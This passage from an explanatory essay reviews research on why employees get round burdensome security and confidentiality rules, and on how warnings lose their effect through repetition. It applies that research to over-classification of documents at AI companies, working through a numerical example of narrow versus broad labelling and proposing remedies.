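The same behaviour is easy to imagine at an AI company. A researcher might paste part of a restricted transcript into an ordinary chat because the approved channel takes a day. Someone with access to a file might read it aloud to a colleague who doesn't have access. At a conference, someone might tell a friend that a training method failed at large scale, without explaining why. This last case is probably the hardest to prevent, because a researcher who gives away a little often learns something in return. Hodges, Haines and Agrawal (2024) point out in *To follow the rules or break them* that employees who can't talk to outsiders may fall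 behind on technology, miss collaborations and lose useful feedback.

Hodges and colleagues also cite a more surprising finding from the 2015 study, that employees reacted worse to rules that disrupted their work than to coercive ones. Those who broke rules generally believed they were serving their employer's interests as well as their own, so a company that looks only for disloyal staff would overlook them.

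The study covers only two organisations, so it can explain how people come to break confidentiality rules but not how often employees in general do so. It is also about rules that disrupt work, which may protect real secrets and so are not necessarily examples of over-classification. If a company correctly restricts a transcript about growing a pathogen, an engineer building a filter may still lose an afternoon getting access to it. A company that marks years of harmless notes as secret is over-classifying them, but this slows nobody down if nobody needs to read them.

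### A limited budget for compliance

Angela Sasse, a computer scientist at University College London, has studied why employees ignore security rules. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations. They found that employees weighed the benefits and drawbacks of compliance for themselves against those they saw for the organisation. The paper compares an employee's willingness to comply to a financial budget that managers can overspend.

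According to the slide deck *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the load people perceive accumulates over tasks and matters more than the load an observer would measure. Suppose each labelled file takes a researcher four extra minutes. Opening three a day adds 12 minutes, which she may hardly notice, but opening 30 adds two hours. If only three of the 30 contain anything dangerous, the other 27 use up most of her patience.

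This idea suggests that over-classification could plausibly make staff careless. An unnecessary label adds to the effort of complying and, if the reader can see that the file is harmless, has no apparent benefit. But 17 interviews aren't enough to establish how much effort people will tolerate, and the interviews were about security policies in general, not unnecessary secrecy.

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), a larger study, describes what happens when rules become too burdensome. It analysed 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with employees of one multinational company in the US and the UK. They worked in areas such as customer service, finance and network maintenance. The interviewers asked about their experience of company policies and did not press them to admit to breaking any.

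All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many nevertheless broke the rules:

| What participants reported | Number out of 118 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures blocked their main task | 53 | Documents from outside could not get through |
| Following the rules slowed them down | 47 | One used an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted the copy |
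| They used unapproved methods to get past a block | 43 | Senders disguised a file by changing its extension |
| Slow IT support forced them to find their own solution | 38 | 13 described people using colleagues' accounts |
| They wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used | 37 | One kept a list on paper |

One new team member waited about four months for access to the systems he needed and got it when he was about to leave. In the meantime, he used other people's logins. At a company with compartments, sharing logins this way would let unauthorised people into a compartment without any attack on the software, and the access log would record the wrong name.

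The researchers called these practices "shadow security" because official security staff and senior managers usually couldn't see them. Employees were often trying to protect information in their own way. For instance, the person who deleted the file from the memory stick was trying to limit the risk, though deleted files can sometimes be recovered. Shadow security also makes real attacks harder to detect, because suspicious activity looks much like employees' workarounds.

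These figures describe volunteers, not employees in general. The participants responded to a company newsletter, and the first 120 to reply got an appointment. People who care about security may have been more likely to volunteer, which would make the staff look more conscientious than they were. Some participants may also have left out their own workarounds because the interviewers didn't press them. The study is more than a decade old, and newer login systems have removed some of the trouble with passwords.

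*Comply or die is dead*, another study by Sasse's group, used 126 interviews and a survey of 1,256 employees. It also identified conflict between security and productive work as a reason for non-compliance. The interviews probably overlap with the 118, so the two studies don't independently confirm the finding. A later study by the group found more examples of shadow security at a different organisation.

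Some interviews come closer to Stewart's concern about credibility. Nineteen participants said that the company managed access rights poorly, for example by leaving passwords active after people left. Eight felt that managers ignored the security problems they reported. One had reported that a contractor received a laptop that still held a director's information. Employees who see such lapses have reason to doubt that the company takes its own rules seriously. These participants, though, were complaining that the company protected some information too little.

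### Doctors, support staff and peer pressure

People can also neglect a rule they know protects something valuable. Binghamton University's *Some employees more likely to adhere to information security policies than others* describes a study of physicians, nurses and support staff at a hospital. One researcher observed staff there for more than two years, and the team also used interviews and surveys. Employees had to lock their computers whenever they stepped away, because the computers gave access to patients' records.

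Physicians were more likely to leave them unlocked because they worried more about the patient in front of them than about a possible data breach. Support staff rarely did, because they thought they were more likely to be punished or dismissed if a breach occurred. The university's summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the difference.

The hospital's patient records are confidential, so it did not over-classify them. Physicians neglected the rule because it competed with urgent work. A senior AI researcher with a launch deadline may likewise ignore a restriction that an administrator follows, even if both consider it justified.

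The support staff's fear of punishment suggests that threats can work, but the results of other research are mixed. *Peers matter* (Yazdanmehra, Wang and Yang, 2020) cites five studies in which deterrence, mostly the threat of sanctions, influenced compliance with security policies and eight in which it had no effect. Results on employees' own motives are also mixed. One study found that people were more likely to comply if they considered the rules legitimate and shared the organisation's values, but another found no significant relationship.

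An employee who sees labels on harmless documents may start to think that the whole system lacks legitimacy. How much legitimacy affects compliance is disputed. If it has little effect, this loss of respect would do less damage than Stewart feared.

Colleagues' influence may explain part of the disagreement. In their own survey of employees, Yazdanmehra and colleagues found that sanctions and personal belief in the rules both had weaker effects on employees who saw a strong culture of following rules, and on those who were easily influenced by their peers. Someone who thinks a label is silly may therefore obey it because everyone else does. Careless habits could also spread among people who have no objection to the rules. In Sasse's interviews, 20 people said their colleagues' behaviour encouraged them to be careful. One participant had a teammate who swapped the mouse buttons and turned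 the screen upside down on any computer left unlocked.

### Repeated warnings and false alarms

Experiments on computer warnings test more directly whether repetition reduces attention, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) reports two such experiments by a team that included Anthony Vance, who also worked on the hospital study. In one, the team recorded participants' brain activity and eye movements as they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell as the warnings were repeated and recovered only partly between days. It fell much less if the warnings changed in appearance.

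The other experiment tested behaviour over three weeks. Participants installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions that some apps requested. They heeded the warnings less as the weeks went by, but again the decline was smaller for people whose warnings changed in appearance.

A label at the top of a page resembles a warning that never changes. These results suggest that even a correct label will lose some of its effect on a person who sees it all day, and that unnecessary labels would make this happen faster. But a warning interrupts someone who has to make an immediate choice, whereas a label stays in the background. Companies also can't keep changing how their labels look, since staff need to recognise them, but they could vary the accompanying text, for example by stating what is dangerous about each document.

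Habituation can occur even if every warning is accurate. Over-classification adds false alarms, so a better comparison is the software many hospitals use to alert doctors when a prescription might be dangerous. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Some overrides were sensible because the alert did not matter for that patient, but a doctor who has dismissed dozens of irrelevant alerts may also dismiss an important one.

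People do not always learn to ignore warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about a website's security certificate, and 70% of Chrome's. Certificate warnings often result from a harmless mistake by the site's owner.

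The gap between the two browsers suggests that a warning's design can matter a lot, although the browsers' users may also have differed. The results also fit the idea that people pay more attention to warnings that are usually right.

Clear instructions can make employees more careful too. In Sasse's interviews, 56 of the 118 participants named communication about security as the main reason they behaved securely. Labels are one form of this communication, because readers who might not recognise a dangerous passage can learn from them that a document needs care. Removing labels from harmless documents should make the remaining labels more useful, but removing too many would leave some people unaware of a real danger.

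### An example with 10,000 documents

Suppose a company has 10,000 documents, 200 of them dangerous. Under a narrow rule, it labels 300 documents, including 180 of the dangerous ones, and misses the other 20. A broad rule that labels 5,000 documents catches 195 of the dangerous ones and reduces the number missed to five.

Suppose the staff can handle 500 documents with full care. Under the narrow rule, that covers all 300 labelled documents, so they protect 180 dangerous ones. Under the broad rule, it covers only one labelled document in ten. If the staff choose these at random, they protect about 20 dangerous ones. The broad rule labels more dangerous documents, but the staff protect far fewer because only 3.9% of the documents it labels are dangerous, compared with 60% under the narrow rule. To protect 180 under the broad rule, they would need to handle more than 4,600 documents with full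 care.

The result changes if staff can recognise danger for themselves or if software enforces the labels. The table shows how many dangerous documents the company protects under different assumptions, and what would happen if it had no labels.

| Assumption | No labels | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff have only the labels to guide them | 10 | About 20 | 180 |
| Staff recognise half of the dangerous documents unaided | About 104 | About 108 | 190 |
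| Software fully protects every labelled document | 0 | 195 | 180 |
| As above, but staff get round one in ten restrictions under the broad rule | 0 | About 176 | 180 |

In the second row, staff give priority to the dangerous documents they recognise, labelled or not, and use any remaining capacity on labelled documents. Their good judgement makes the broad rule much less harmful, but it also makes the labels nearly useless, because staff protect only about four more documents than they would with no labels. Under the narrow rule, they can handle every labelled document carefully and still have time for the ten unlabelled dangerous documents they recognise.

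Software enforcement reverses the result because fatigue doesn't weaken it. If the software can block every improper attempt to open or copy a labelled file, the broad rule protects 15 more dangerous documents than the narrow one. The broad rule also restricts 4,685 more harmless documents, or about 312 for each extra dangerous one. It could still be worthwhile if one of the 15 contained a complete method for making a weapon.

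However, the advantage disappears if staff get round even 8% of the restrictions under the broad rule and none under the narrow one. The interviews suggest this could happen, since staff can get round software too, by borrowing accounts and making local copies. Software also cannot stop an employee from describing a document to a friend, so the first two rows are the better guide for algorithmic insights, which people can pass on in conversation.

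The example assumes that each person's care has a fixed limit. If Stewart was right, the broad rule would also make people less willing to take care. If the staff protected 250 documents instead of 500, they would cover about ten dangerous ones under the broad rule and 150 under the narrow one. But real employees seldom choose at random which documents to protect, and they can take some care with many documents instead of full care with a few, so the gap between 180 and 20 is probably larger than it would be in a real company.

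### What the studies measured

These studies provide evidence for separate steps in the argument, and some of them were not about secrecy. None compared staff under narrow labelling with staff under broad labelling.

| Study | Who or what it covered | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hannah and Robertson | Employees of two high-tech organisations | Responses to disruptive confidentiality rules |
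| Beautement and colleagues | 17 employees of two companies | Costs and benefits that employees see in security rules |
| Kirlappos and colleagues | 118 employees of one company | Responses to burdensome security rules |
| Binghamton University | Three professional groups at a hospital | Differences in compliance with security policy, such as locking computers |
| Yazdanmehra and colleagues | Employees who answered a survey | Sanctions, belief in the rules and social influence |
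| Vance and colleagues | Laboratory participants and phone users | Repetition of warnings |
| Akhawe and Felt | Users of two web browsers | Responses to real warnings |

The evidence that burdensome rules lead to workarounds is fairly strong, because similar accounts come from several kinds of workplace. Experiments also provide good evidence that repetition reduces attention to warnings. Much less evidence supports the claim that unnecessary labels make people disrespect necessary ones. Some Defense Department staff saw inconsistent labels, which apparently made most of them more cautious when they wrote their own documents. The department's inspector general did not test whether they also handled other people's documents less carefully.

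None of the studies covered the staff of an AI company. The employees Hannah and Robertson studied are probably the most similar, but an AI researcher may have stronger reasons both to obey the rules and to disobey them. Someone who has read a model's instructions for growing a pathogen doesn't need a label to know that they are dangerous. A colleague who works on training methods may think most restrictions protect the company's profits, and may be used to discussing such methods with friends at other companies.

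An AI company could test Stewart's claim on its own staff. It could review the labels in a randomly chosen half of its teams, remove the unnecessary ones, and leave the other half unchanged for six months. To compare how the two halves handled documents that clearly deserved their labels, it would count restricted files in open channels, shared accounts and transfers outside approved systems. If the teams with reviewed labels made fewer mistakes, over-classification would be the likely cause of the difference. The company would need to count mistakes the same way in both groups, and a log of slips and near-misses like METR's would help. It should also check that removing labels hadn't exposed anything dangerous.

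### Remedies that the evidence supports

The best-supported remedy is to make the secure way of working quick. In Sasse's interviews, 19 people said they behaved securely because doing so took little effort or came with another change at work. One of them was moving to an office where nobody had a fixed desk, so everyone would have to put their papers away each evening. Sumantra Sarkar, who worked on the hospital study, recommends sensors that lock a computer when its user walks away and unlock it when the user returns. An AI company might do the equivalent by answering access requests within an hour. RAND's experts disagreed about whether strict security was worth the lost productivity, but a rule that slows people down too much may not even provide the intended security.

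Security staff should also treat workarounds as information about their rules. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend involving employees in designing security measures and continuing to monitor how those measures affect their work. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a rule works, because people who have found a way round it have no need to complain. If 20 people share one login, the company should find out why they can't get their own before it disciplines them. It also has to respond when employees report problems, or they will stop reporting them.

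Team managers need training as well. In the same interviews, 57 participants said they learned about security mainly by talking with their manager or colleagues, and 29 said their managers decided who could access data. Yet none of the three managers in the study had received security training. If managers make up their own rules, the same label could mean different things from team to team.

Hannah and Robertson advise companies to explain why their rules exist. The findings on legitimacy are mixed, so it is uncertain how much this would help, but a short explanation takes little effort to write. An authorised reader who saw the label "restricted because page 4 corrects a step in growing a pathogen" would know which page needed care. Writing explanations would also expose bad labels, since an author who couldn't give a reason for the restriction would have grounds to leave the document unlabelled.

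There is less evidence for heavier penalties. Fear of dismissal seems to have made the hospital's support staff careful, but eight of the 13 deterrence studies that Yazdanmehra and colleagues cite found no effect. Punishment may also discourage people from admitting mistakes, which is why Conjecture promised leniency for accidental leaks. Penalties make more sense for deliberate leaks than for workarounds that managers have tolerated for years.

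The case for using fewer labels depends more on arithmetic and on the experiments with warnings than on studies of secrecy. A company that is afraid of missing a sensitive document could use two levels. In the example, it would put the 300 documents covered by the narrow rule in the upper level and the other 4,700 in the lower one. Software would protect all 5,000, but staff would need to take special care with only 300, including in conversation. This works only if the upper level stays small. Unsure authors will tend to choose the upper level, so someone other than the author should regularly check a sample of its documents and move the harmless ones down.
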